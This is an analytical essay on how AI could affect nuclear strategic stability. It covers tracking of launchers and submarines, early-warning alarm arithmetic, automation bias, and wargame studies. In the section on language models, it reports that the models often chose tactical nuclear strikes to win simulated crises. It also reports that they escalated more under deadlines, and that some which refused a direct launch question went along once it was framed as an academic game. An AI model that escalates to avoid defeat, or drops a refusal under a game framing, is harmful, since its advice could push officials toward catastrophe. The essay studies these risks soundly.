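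Schelling's views were closer to brinkmanship. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* opens with his 1966 remark that raising the risk of a larger war is a main consequence of limited war, and potentially a main purpose. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should aim to frighten Moscow into bargaining, not to win battles. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes Paul Nitze's objection that each side might double the other's last strike until one decided to take the advantage of a full first strike. At about the same time, Schelling was writing a book with Morton Halperin on how to make an unwanted nuclear war less likely. Each project made sense separately, but his advice to Kennedy relied on a danger that the book was meant to reduce.

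Johnson rejects the red-line model and thinks AI-enabled weapons would make small wars more dangerous by leaving less time to think, adding to the confusion of battle, and creating new kinds of accident and misunderstanding. He allows that AI could improve warning, but doubts that this would make states safer. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that better brakes would not make the game of Chicken safer because the drivers would go faster.

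Johnson supports his case with two fictional crises over Taiwan, set in 2030. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat accidentally sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 6:30 a.m. Both governments use AI systems for strategic advice. At 7:20 the American system recommends a show of force, and Washington sends a bomber. The Chinese system warns of a possible American attack and recommends a conventional first strike, which China's military leaders approve at 7:50. At 7:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and a nuclear exchange follows. In the second, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their commanders attack an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs a Chinese nuclear submarine base, and China eventually detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

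The stories show how a small conflict could turn nuclear without anyone planning it, but not how likely that is. Johnson says he is illustrating, not predicting, and concedes that nobody can falsify hypotheses of this kind. He still concludes that the stories support the brinkmanship model, but that conclusion is too strong because he chose what would happen in them.

The two stories also don't test Snyder's claim that nuclear stability encourages small wars. The first begins with an accident, and the second with an ailing Chinese president who wants to secure his legacy. A better test would have a government start a small war because it trusts the nuclear stalemate to keep the war small. The first story is not a clear failure of crisis stability in Acton's sense either. Chinese leaders attack out of fear, but with conventional weapons, and the United States uses nuclear weapons to stop that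 attack, not because it expects a nuclear one.

The conflicts in this table all depend on assumptions that may not hold for a particular pair of rivals.

| Choice or condition | What a state may gain | What it may lose | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning instead of new missiles | Credible retaliation without a build-up | Time to check a false alarm | Too few missiles would survive if the state waited |
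| Inspection from the air | Reassurance that no attack is coming | Concealment of its forces | The rival can use what it sees to aim at them |
| More missiles on both sides | Less reason to fear a disarming strike | Money, and restraint in the arms race | Attackers fire blind, with one warhead per missile |
| Equal cuts on both sides | Smaller and cheaper arsenals | Missiles that would survive an attack | The cuts remove forces that are hard to find |
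| Damage limitation | Fewer conventional wars, and less harm in a nuclear one | Calm in a crisis, and restraint in the arms race | The rival expects the state to take more risks |
| Secure retaliation on both sides | Little reason for anyone to strike first | Peace at lower levels of violence | Leaders trust that small wars will stay small |

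## AI that finds missile launchers and submarines

A state that hopes to limit damage to itself by striking first has to know where its opponent's weapons are. Silos don't move, but missiles on trucks and in submarines are harder to find. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding truck-mounted missiles. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an American effort to train software to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing a nuclear launch, and to help track its missiles in a crisis.

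### From sensor to strike

An attacker has to complete six steps to destroy a hidden missile, and a failure at any one of them can save it.

| Step | What it involves | What machine learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Taking images, picking up radio signals or sound | Little, because coverage depends on the number and type of sensors |
| Detect | Noticing that something is there | A lot for images, less for faint sounds in a noisy sea |
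| Identify | Telling a launcher from an ordinary truck, or a submarine from a whale | A lot, if the training examples resemble what the sensors will meet in a war |
| Keep track | Following the target through gaps in coverage | Some, by combining sensors and predicting movement |
| Pass the location on | Informing commanders, getting a decision, aiming a weapon | Some, though leaders still need time to decide |
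| Hit | Arriving before the target has moved away | Almost nothing, because flight time depends on the weapon and the distance |

Missile flight time limits how much faster analysis can help. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles would need hours to reach nuclear targets inside Russia or China. Suppose, using invented times, that a satellite takes 7 minutes to image an area, analysts take an hour to find a launcher, commanders take 10 minutes to act, and the missile flies for 30 minutes. In those 107 minutes, a truck carrying the launcher at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 71 kilometres. If software does the analysts' work in one minute, the total falls to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 kilometres. The area that could contain the truck shrinks by four-fifths, but it is still about 3,200 square kilometres, and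 even instant analysis would save only one more minute.

### Launchers on roads

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. A satellite could have seen all four at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but persistent radar coverage from space has been too expensive to build. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The system could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. A second mode, for detecting moving vehicles, could have observed fairly fast ones 40 to 67 percent of the time on the most optimistic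 assumptions, but it would have lost any launcher that parked.

Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. But each covers only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that a satellite in the 2007 study would have covered. Covering the same area as one of those larger satellites would therefore take about a hundred small ones, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, while one more large satellite would have cost about $1 billion. The saving per square kilometre is modest, although a hundred satellites would pass over any one place more often and be harder to shoot down.

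Machine learning should help most with identification, but when targets are rare, false alerts can outnumber correct ones. If there were 40 launchers among 100,000 trucks of similar size, a program that recognised 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other trucks would produce 38 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about one truck in 2,600. An attacker can improve these odds by looking again with a different sensor or by following vehicles from when they leave a missile base.

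A program can also be much less accurate than it appears. The US Air Force trained one to recognise a missile seen at a slant, then tested it on data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its own success rate at 90 percent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that test was reported in 2021, but developers may still lack realistic data for training and testing, because a rival state may never show its best camouflage in peacetime.

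An attacker that finds a launcher can fire enough warheads to cover everywhere it might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes from several to a dozen warheads if the launcher has to stay on one road, and several dozen if it can use other roads or drive across country. The running example has assumed that two of A's warheads always destroy a truck. If each truck took 12 instead, and A used 120 of its 200 warheads on B's silos, it would have enough left for only 6 trucks. B would keep 34 missiles, almost as many as before A had the software.

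To get back to two warheads per truck, A would need to update its missiles' targets in flight. The United States has avoided giving its nuclear missiles this ability, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Its ballistic warheads also can't manoeuvre once they separate from the missile, about 10 minutes after launch.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China's DF-31 launchers were not guaranteed to survive a US attack, because the United States had so many weapons. He also thought that fairly simple countermeasures could defeat the space radar the United States was then planning, so neither country could be completely confident about whether the launchers would survive.

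### Submarines at sea

Seawater blocks almost all radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. According to Finabel (2026), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, the American network of seabed microphones at its peak could only narrow a submarine's location to a circle with a radius of about 97 kilometres. Aircraft then had to search that area, which is roughly the size of Belgium.

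American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why searching such an area takes longer than one might expect. A searcher that sweeps the whole area once is certain to pass a stationary target, but a moving submarine may wander into a part already searched. If one full sweep takes time T and the submarine moves at random, the chance of having found it by time t is

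1 − e^(−t/T).

One sweep gives a 63 percent chance of finding the target. A 95 percent chance takes about three times as long, and a 99 percent chance takes more than four times as long.

Suppose an underwater drone can hear a submarine 10 kilometres away on either side and travels at 10 kilometres an hour (invented figures, and generous ones for a quiet submarine). It would sweep 200 square kilometres an hour, so a thousand drones would need 50 hours to sweep 10 million square kilometres and 150 hours to have a 95 percent chance of finding one submarine. If five submarines were at sea, the chance of finding them all in those 150 hours would be about 77 percent. The drones would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had found the last.

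Following a submarine quietly is difficult because listening reveals the direction of a sound but not reliably its distance. The follower has to manoeuvre to locate the submarine, which usually requires being faster than it without being heard. Drones lack the endurance for this, and drones that share what they hear may be detected as a result. Horowitz points to the same limits of size, power and communication, and adds that monitoring even British or Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

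Machine learning can help pick out a submarine's sound from the background. But a search involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. A more sensitive program misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms, and beyond a certain rate of false alarms the tracking fails however much computing power is available. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

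Satellites can sometimes detect the waves a submarine makes. Fetter and Sankaran put these waves at 10 to 20 centimetres for a shallow, fast submarine, and a radar satellite might detect them if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would make no detectable waves, and missile submarines on patrol can move that slowly.

Russia and China rely less on the open ocean. They keep their missile submarines in waters near home, where aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can protect them. An American submarine hunting there is also being hunted. If it needs 30 days on average to find its target, and the defender's sensors need 10 days on average to find it, the chance that the defender succeeds first is (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/30), or 75 percent. Stefanick argues that better sensors will mostly help the defender, who can install and maintain them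 close to home, and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often track Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Stefanick quotes a former commander of the Pacific Fleet who recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet submarines were and having an attack submarine trailing those at sea. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage because Russian and Chinese submarines have become quieter. Still, the episode shows that a state's submarines can be trackable for years before it adapts.

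### AI that helps the hider

A state can hide its missile launchers in many ways that don't require AI, such as hanging netting over roads, parking launchers in tunnels, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked exactly like a common commercial truck. Even in the sharpest satellite image, it would have been indistinguishable from hundreds of thousands of other trucks.

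AI makes new kinds of deception possible. Fetter and Sankaran suggest using generative AI to imitate the radio signals of missile units, with hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every real one. A hider can also attack the recognition software. Researchers have found that changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a program misclassify it. Changes designed to fool one program often fool others, so the hider doesn't need a copy of its rival's software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such attacks, though they found no single attack that works against every program. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) treats such methods as a threat to AI analysis of satellite images.

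Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the fullest case that AI will favour the side hiding its forces. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI will not make the battlefield transparent, because no amount of data removes the problem of reasoning under uncertainty. He expects states to build what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book, describes these as whole systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Geist thinks such systems would favour whichever side wants to confuse the other, because fakery is cheap and effective.

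The possibility of using decoys is a good argument that an attacker could not be sure of finding every target, but a weaker argument that a crisis would stay calm. The defender cannot test its decoys against the attacker's secret software, so it may doubt them even when they work. A state could also use the same tools to fake preparations for an attack, which would make its rival think war more likely. In addition, a decoy that works against a camera may not work against radar or a spy.

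### The software in three models

Now suppose A's software does work, A can hit the trucks it finds, and both states know this. The numbers are still invented.

If A struck first in a crisis, fewer of B's missiles would survive to hit back, so A's loss from striking first falls from 80 to 40. Its loss from going second is still 100, so its critical probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If A's leaders put the chance of an attack by B at 0.5, they now prefer to strike (an expected loss of 40, against 50 from waiting). The software does not reduce the damage A could do to B, so B's critical probability stays at 0.8, and the Kent–Thaler index falls from 0.64 to 0.32.

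The software cuts the share of B's warheads that would survive an attack from half to a quarter, so B needs 200 warheads instead of 100 to have 50 left. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expected arms races because building more weapons is one way to offset better tracking.

Deterrence also fails if the chance that enough of B's weapons survive falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The chance of retaliation then falls from 0.73 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.4, so A would expect to lose 40 by attacking but gain 50.

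Weaker software would not produce all three effects. Suppose it cut A's loss from striking first only to 70, the surviving share from 50 to 45 percent, and the chance that enough weapons survive to 0.8. A would still need to think an attack 70 percent likely before striking first, and the chance of retaliation would be about 0.65, enough to deter A. But B would still have a reason to build, because it would want 111 warheads instead of 100.

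The results also depend on what each side knows and does. This table shows the critical probability and the chance of retaliation as A sees them, and the number of warheads B thinks it needs.

| Case | A's critical probability | Warheads B thinks it needs | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.8 | 100 | 0.73 |
| A can track, and both know it | 0.4 | 200 | 0.41 |
| B hides better in response | 0.8 | 100, plus decoys | 0.73 |
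| Both can track | 0.4 (B's is also 0.4) | 200 (so does A) | 0.41 (in either direction) |
| A wrongly believes it can track | 0.4 | 100 | 0.41 |
| B wrongly fears that A can track | 0.8 | 200 | 0.73 |

**B hides better.** Suppose B puts 120 convincing decoys among its 40 trucks. The software still finds three-quarters of the vehicles, but 90 of the 120 it finds are decoys. After assigning warheads to the silos, A has enough left for 40 vehicles, of which about 10 would be real. B keeps about 30 missiles and can still retaliate, without having added a warhead. By Acton's definition the arms race is still unstable, because B improved its forces out of fear. Some forms of hiding also make a crisis worse. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a state might use anti-satellite weapons to open gaps in coverage through which its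 launchers could move. A rival could easily mistake this for the start of an attack.

**Both sides can track.** On land, this is the most dangerous case in the table. The index falls to 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and each state knows that the other's threshold has fallen too. At sea, tracking on both sides may do less harm, because each side can use its sensors to help clear hunters from the waters where its own submarines patrol. China is investing heavily in undersea tracking. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that is meant to expose American and allied submarines in the western Pacific. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls the country's wider undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. American missile submarines could avoid much of such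 a network by patrolling elsewhere, while Chinese submarines that stay near home might benefit from it directly.

**A wrongly believes it can track B's missiles.** The index calculated from actual losses is still 0.64, so an analyst who knew the true state of the forces would see nothing wrong. But if A estimated a 50 percent chance of attack, it would strike, expecting to lose 40, and would lose 80. It might also attack for gain, expecting to lose 41 when the true figure is 73. If A's software performed like the Air Force program, A might expect to destroy 36 of B's 40 trucks but destroy only 10, leaving B with 30 missiles, more than enough to retaliate. Horowitz thinks this kind of overconfidence is most likely early in a technology's life, when expectations exceed performance. B might not react, because it may not know what A believes.

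**B wrongly fears that A can track its forces.** A knows that it can't, so it is still deterred and has no new reason to strike. But B may still double its arsenal, adopt launch on warning, or raise its estimate of the chance that A will attack. A could try to reassure B, but proving that its satellites can't find launchers would mean revealing how they work, and B might suspect a trick. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting very advanced AI if they believe it would let its owner dominate everyone else. They would have this incentive even if the belief were false.

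### Could AI end mutual vulnerability?

Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They accept that AI is well suited to finding launchers in large amounts of data and might reduce by orders of magnitude the area an attacker has to bombard. They are doubtful mainly because an attacker has to find almost everything at once. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. The attacker also can't rehearse. As Lalwani puts it, a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have to decide whether to believe it.

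They also expect the threatened state to respond, often with cheap measures that don't require advanced AI. They accept that one side could get ahead for a time, as the United States did against Soviet submarines. Citing work by Long and Green, Winter-Levy says that even then the Americans were never able to carry out a disarming strike. Both see more uncertainty if AI improved too quickly for rivals to respond.

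In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to prevent launch on warning, destroy submarines, launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these tasks have been physically possible but too expensive. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading state could build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors for about a tenth of the present cost while its rival still paid full price. A state that responded by building more missiles would spend more on each missile than the leader would spend to defeat it.

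The size of the saving is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research, development and overheads make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching rockets would also have to drop by at least two-thirds. Pimpale expects some of this drop, since production also involves engineers' time and components can cost far more than their materials. In another example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, against a missile costing $1 million. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile.

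In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale expects AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s. That may be too cautious, since models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But even with faster design, a state would still need time to test hardware, launch thousands of satellites and build interceptors. Pimpale estimates a total of two to five years from when a state has a large enough lead, and concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

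The disagreement is sharpest over submarines. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites to spot wakes, lasers that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and drones to follow them. If Fetter and Sankaran are right that a slow, deep submarine leaves no detectable waves, more radar satellites would not help. Stefanick likewise knows of no demonstrated sensor that could track submarines from space with few enough false alarms. Cheaper satellites would help more with finding launchers, because radar can already detect trucks and the main obstacle has been the number of satellites.

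Pimpale considers a surprise strike in peacetime the most feasible attack, and it may not require tracking launchers, because Russia and China normally keep theirs in garrison at known locations. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders might need 15 or more to assess the warning and order retaliation. Better tracking matters once a crisis has begun and the launchers have dispersed. A state worried about both a surprise strike and better tracking might keep more launchers on the road all the time, but this would create more opportunities for accidents.

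Horowitz is also doubtful about a disarming strike, mainly because launchers would move while the attacker was relaying their positions and sending weapons. The attacker would have to trust several uncertain technologies to work together against an enemy trying to hide. He adds that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and fast long-range weapons all improved sooner than most experts expect.

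The argument that a disarming strike would fail is strongest for states with quiet submarines and many launchers. A state with a few dozen launchers, a short road network and no submarine that can stay hidden would have much less protection. Horowitz thinks that states that see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be the most tempted to automate them.

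## AI in early warning and crisis advice

A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack needs early warning of it. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning and decide how to respond. Hypersonic weapons that steer around sensors could cut this to less than ten minutes.

The argument that AI would help starts from this shortage of time. If software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have more time to think. Horowitz adds that people make snap judgements under pressure and reason more carefully when they have time. Software also doesn't get tired or angry, so it might identify a false alarm that a tired officer would believe. This argument is about crisis stability because it concerns leaders who might launch out of a mistaken fear of attack.

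The main argument against AI in early warning also concerns crisis stability. There are no records of large nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. Boulanin (2019) warned in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that such software can fail badly when a task differs slightly from its training, and that an opponent might defeat it by tricking a sensor. People may also trust the software too much. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the software, or that the military might have abolished the post.

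### What an alarm tells a leader

Suppose state A has a system that watches state B for signs of a nuclear attack, and that on any day of a crisis the chance that B attacks is 1 in 10,000 (all numbers here are invented). The system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the days without one. In 10 million such days there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 9 percent of its alarms would be real attacks.

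Now suppose AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000. There would be about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 990 real ones, so an alarm would mean a real attack about half the time. Alarms would be less than a fifth as common, but much more believable.

Whether this makes A safer depends on its critical probability for striking first, which in the running example was 0.8 when A could not find B's mobile launchers and 0.4 when it could. At 0.8, A's leaders would wait after an alarm from either system. At 0.4, they would wait after an alarm from the old system but strike after an alarm from the new one, and about half of those strikes would be mistakes. In that case, the improved warning would raise A's chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake from zero to 1 in 10,000 a day, or about 0.3 percent over a 30-day crisis.

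Even more accurate warning would reduce this danger. If false alarms came on only one day in a million, 99 percent of alarms would be real attacks, and mistaken strikes would be a hundred times rarer. The risk is greatest when the system has just become reliable enough for leaders to act on it.

The result also depends on how tense the crisis is. If the daily chance of attack rose to 1 in 1,000, even the old system's alarms would be correct half the time.

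| Chance of attack that day | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Strike if the critical probability is 0.4? | Strike if it is 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% | Yes | Yes |

Forces that are hard to destroy therefore make a mistaken strike less likely, but they don't rule it out in a bad enough crisis. The table also applies only if A could still destroy B's missiles on the ground. If an alarm meant they were already in the air, A would gain less from striking and its threshold would be higher, unless it expected to lose its own missiles by waiting.

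A's leaders could also check a second warning system. Suppose an alarm from the old system puts the chance of attack at 9 percent, and the second system is just as accurate and fails independently. If the second system also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 99 percent; if it does not, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. The few minutes this check takes may be worth more than any improvement to the first system, which supports Horowitz's point about gaining time. But if both systems use software trained on the same simulated attacks, they may make the same mistake, and the second alarm would add little.

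All of this assumes that A knows its false-alarm rate. Horowitz doubts that militaries would rely on poorly tested software for this job, since they test their systems strictly and want to keep control of their weapons. But testing can't easily establish a rate this low. To be 95 percent confident that false alarms come on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, A would have to run the system for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Simulations would be faster, but they would show only how the system handles events its designers had imagined.

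Tests also can't show how often somebody will try to deceive the system. If a third party that wanted a war triggered a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 crisis days, only 8 percent of the new system's alarms would signal a real attack. A's leaders might still believe the figure was 50 percent.

### Warning as a deterrent, and as a target

Early warning also affects deterrence. In the earlier silo example, B's threat to launch on warning was enough to deter A. But suppose A knows that most of B's alarms are false and thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that B's leaders would act on one. The overall chance of retaliation, including the small chance that B waits and can still retaliate, is then about 0.3, below the 0.5 needed to deter A. If better software made B's alarms more believable and raised A's estimate from 0.3 to 0.8, the overall chance would be about 0.66, enough to deter A.

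B's leaders would therefore have a reason to want better warning even if it made a mistaken launch more likely. Better warning could also make them more willing to rely on launch on warning instead of building more missiles.

But A could try to regain its advantage by learning to jam, hack or destroy B's sensors. B might respond with spare satellites, and the two could enter an arms race over sensors while their warhead numbers stayed the same. This race would also make a crisis more dangerous. If a working system detects 99 percent of attacks, a day without an alarm lowers the chance that B is under attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. If the system has been blinded, the lack of an alarm no longer lowers that chance, and B's leaders may take the loss of their satellites as the start of an attack.

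### Trusting software too much or too little

Horowitz expects AI's effect on stability to change as people gain experience with it. He thinks the most dangerous stage is the early one, which he calls the automation bias period, when people are overconfident in AI and don't look for errors. In the example, they would believe an alarm was 50 percent likely to be real when the true figure was 9 percent.

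A trust gap may follow, in which people remain wary of the software because of past accidents and disappointments, even though it has improved. Horowitz compares this to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loading ones that already worked well. In early warning, officers might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. In the last period, called calibration, people's trust in the software matches its performance.

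Horowitz acknowledges that a little too much distrust might be a useful hedge against automation bias. In the example, if A had a threshold of 0.4 and wrongly thought the new system's alarms were only 9 percent likely to be real, A would never strike by mistake. He also notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype.

Calibration may be especially hard in missile warning, because officers see false alarms but never a real attack. They can learn how often the software is wrong when it raises an alarm, but not how often it would miss an attack. Frequent software updates would make this harder, since experience with one version may not apply to the next.

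Some of the evidence that people over-rely on machines comes from flight simulators. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them to respond to events, but it gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, while students without it missed an average of 0.18.

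The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Petrov avoided this kind of error in 1983. The students who missed events because the aid did not flag them made the opposite error, which in missile warning would mean overlooking a real attack.

Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people worse when it fails, and in nuclear warning one such failure could matter more than the average.

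In a follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling people that they must check the aid's instructions made no difference either, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside each one. Teaching people about automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. These results suggest that a second officer or a line in the manual may not be enough to prevent such errors.

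Skitka's results also complicate Horowitz's view that automation bias comes from overconfidence. On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. People may defer to a machine because doing so saves effort or seems to relieve them of responsibility, even if they don't rate the machine especially highly.

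Horowitz's idea that trust in AI rises and then falls with knowledge has more direct support. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly or fully obscured picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. Among people who received AI suggestions, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most.

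The pattern fits the theory, but the main measure counts every change of answer, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong, so it includes people who used the AI well by switching to a correct answer. The study compared people with different backgrounds at one time, so it can't show that a military would pass through the same stages over the years. Horowitz and Kahn reasonably argue that the public can stand in for junior staff who identify aircraft, but a general interpreting an apparent nuclear attack faces a very different task.

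### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model could affect a crisis by summarising intelligence or suggesting responses. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how such models reason by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear states in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

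At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, although the models sometimes reduced their level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. One of the two actions GPT-5.2 had originally chosen was already a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes.

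Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, its reasoning was that it was behind, had no turns left to recover, and would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained than it was. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed.

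Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models might behave differently. All three have since been superseded.

The games may not have measured crisis stability. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear use wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count destroyed cities, so escalation was often a good way to win. GPT-5.2's reasoning also suggests that it used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, not because it feared an imminent nuclear attack. Acton's definition of crisis stability excludes avoiding defeat as a motive.

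One scenario concerned fear of attack. Each model read in its briefing that the other side was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Leaders who believed this would have a very high estimate of the chance of attack and a very low critical probability, so they would naturally conclude that they should strike first. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another game with the same briefing, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and it opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. This is some evidence that the two models handle a frightening report differently, but it comes from only a few games.

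The study mostly measured how readily the models escalated when doing so benefited them. A better test of crisis stability would change only the share of each side's weapons that would survive a first strike. If models used nuclear weapons more often as that share fell, they would be responding to the incentive to strike first that theories of crisis stability describe.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the wording of a prompt changes the choices of nine models in a game where only one of two fictional states has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins. Neither state has to fear a nuclear attack from a rival without nuclear weapons, so the game is a poor test of crisis stability. Several models refused to answer a direct question about whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. What a model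 does in a game may therefore differ from what it would tell an official who asked for advice.

Leo Keay ran simulations with more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and repeated them hundreds of times. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, Keay reports that nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional war, and that it usually stayed limited. Exercises with human players produced similar results. But the model had already been given military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so its agreement with human strategists is weaker evidence than it might seem.

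AI Frontiers argues that studies like Payne's address the wrong danger, because political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. This is a good reason to doubt that a president would launch on a chatbot's advice, but it is less reassuring about the information that reaches the president. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, warns that language models used outside nuclear command could shape intelligence assessments without the leaders who read them knowing. If a one-sided summary raised a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 0.3 to 0.5, the estimate would pass a critical probability of 0.4 without anyone asking a machine whether to launch.

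AI Frontiers notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and software that drafts options quickly may supply those ideas. Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Leaders would then at least know which assessments to question, although the students in Skitka's study knew that their aid was fallible and followed it anyway.

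### Where accidents belong

A relationship between two nuclear states could have crisis, arms-race and deterrence stability and still end in nuclear war. Suppose a fault in one state's command software sends a valid launch order when neither side fears an attack, neither has a reason to build more missiles, and both can retaliate.

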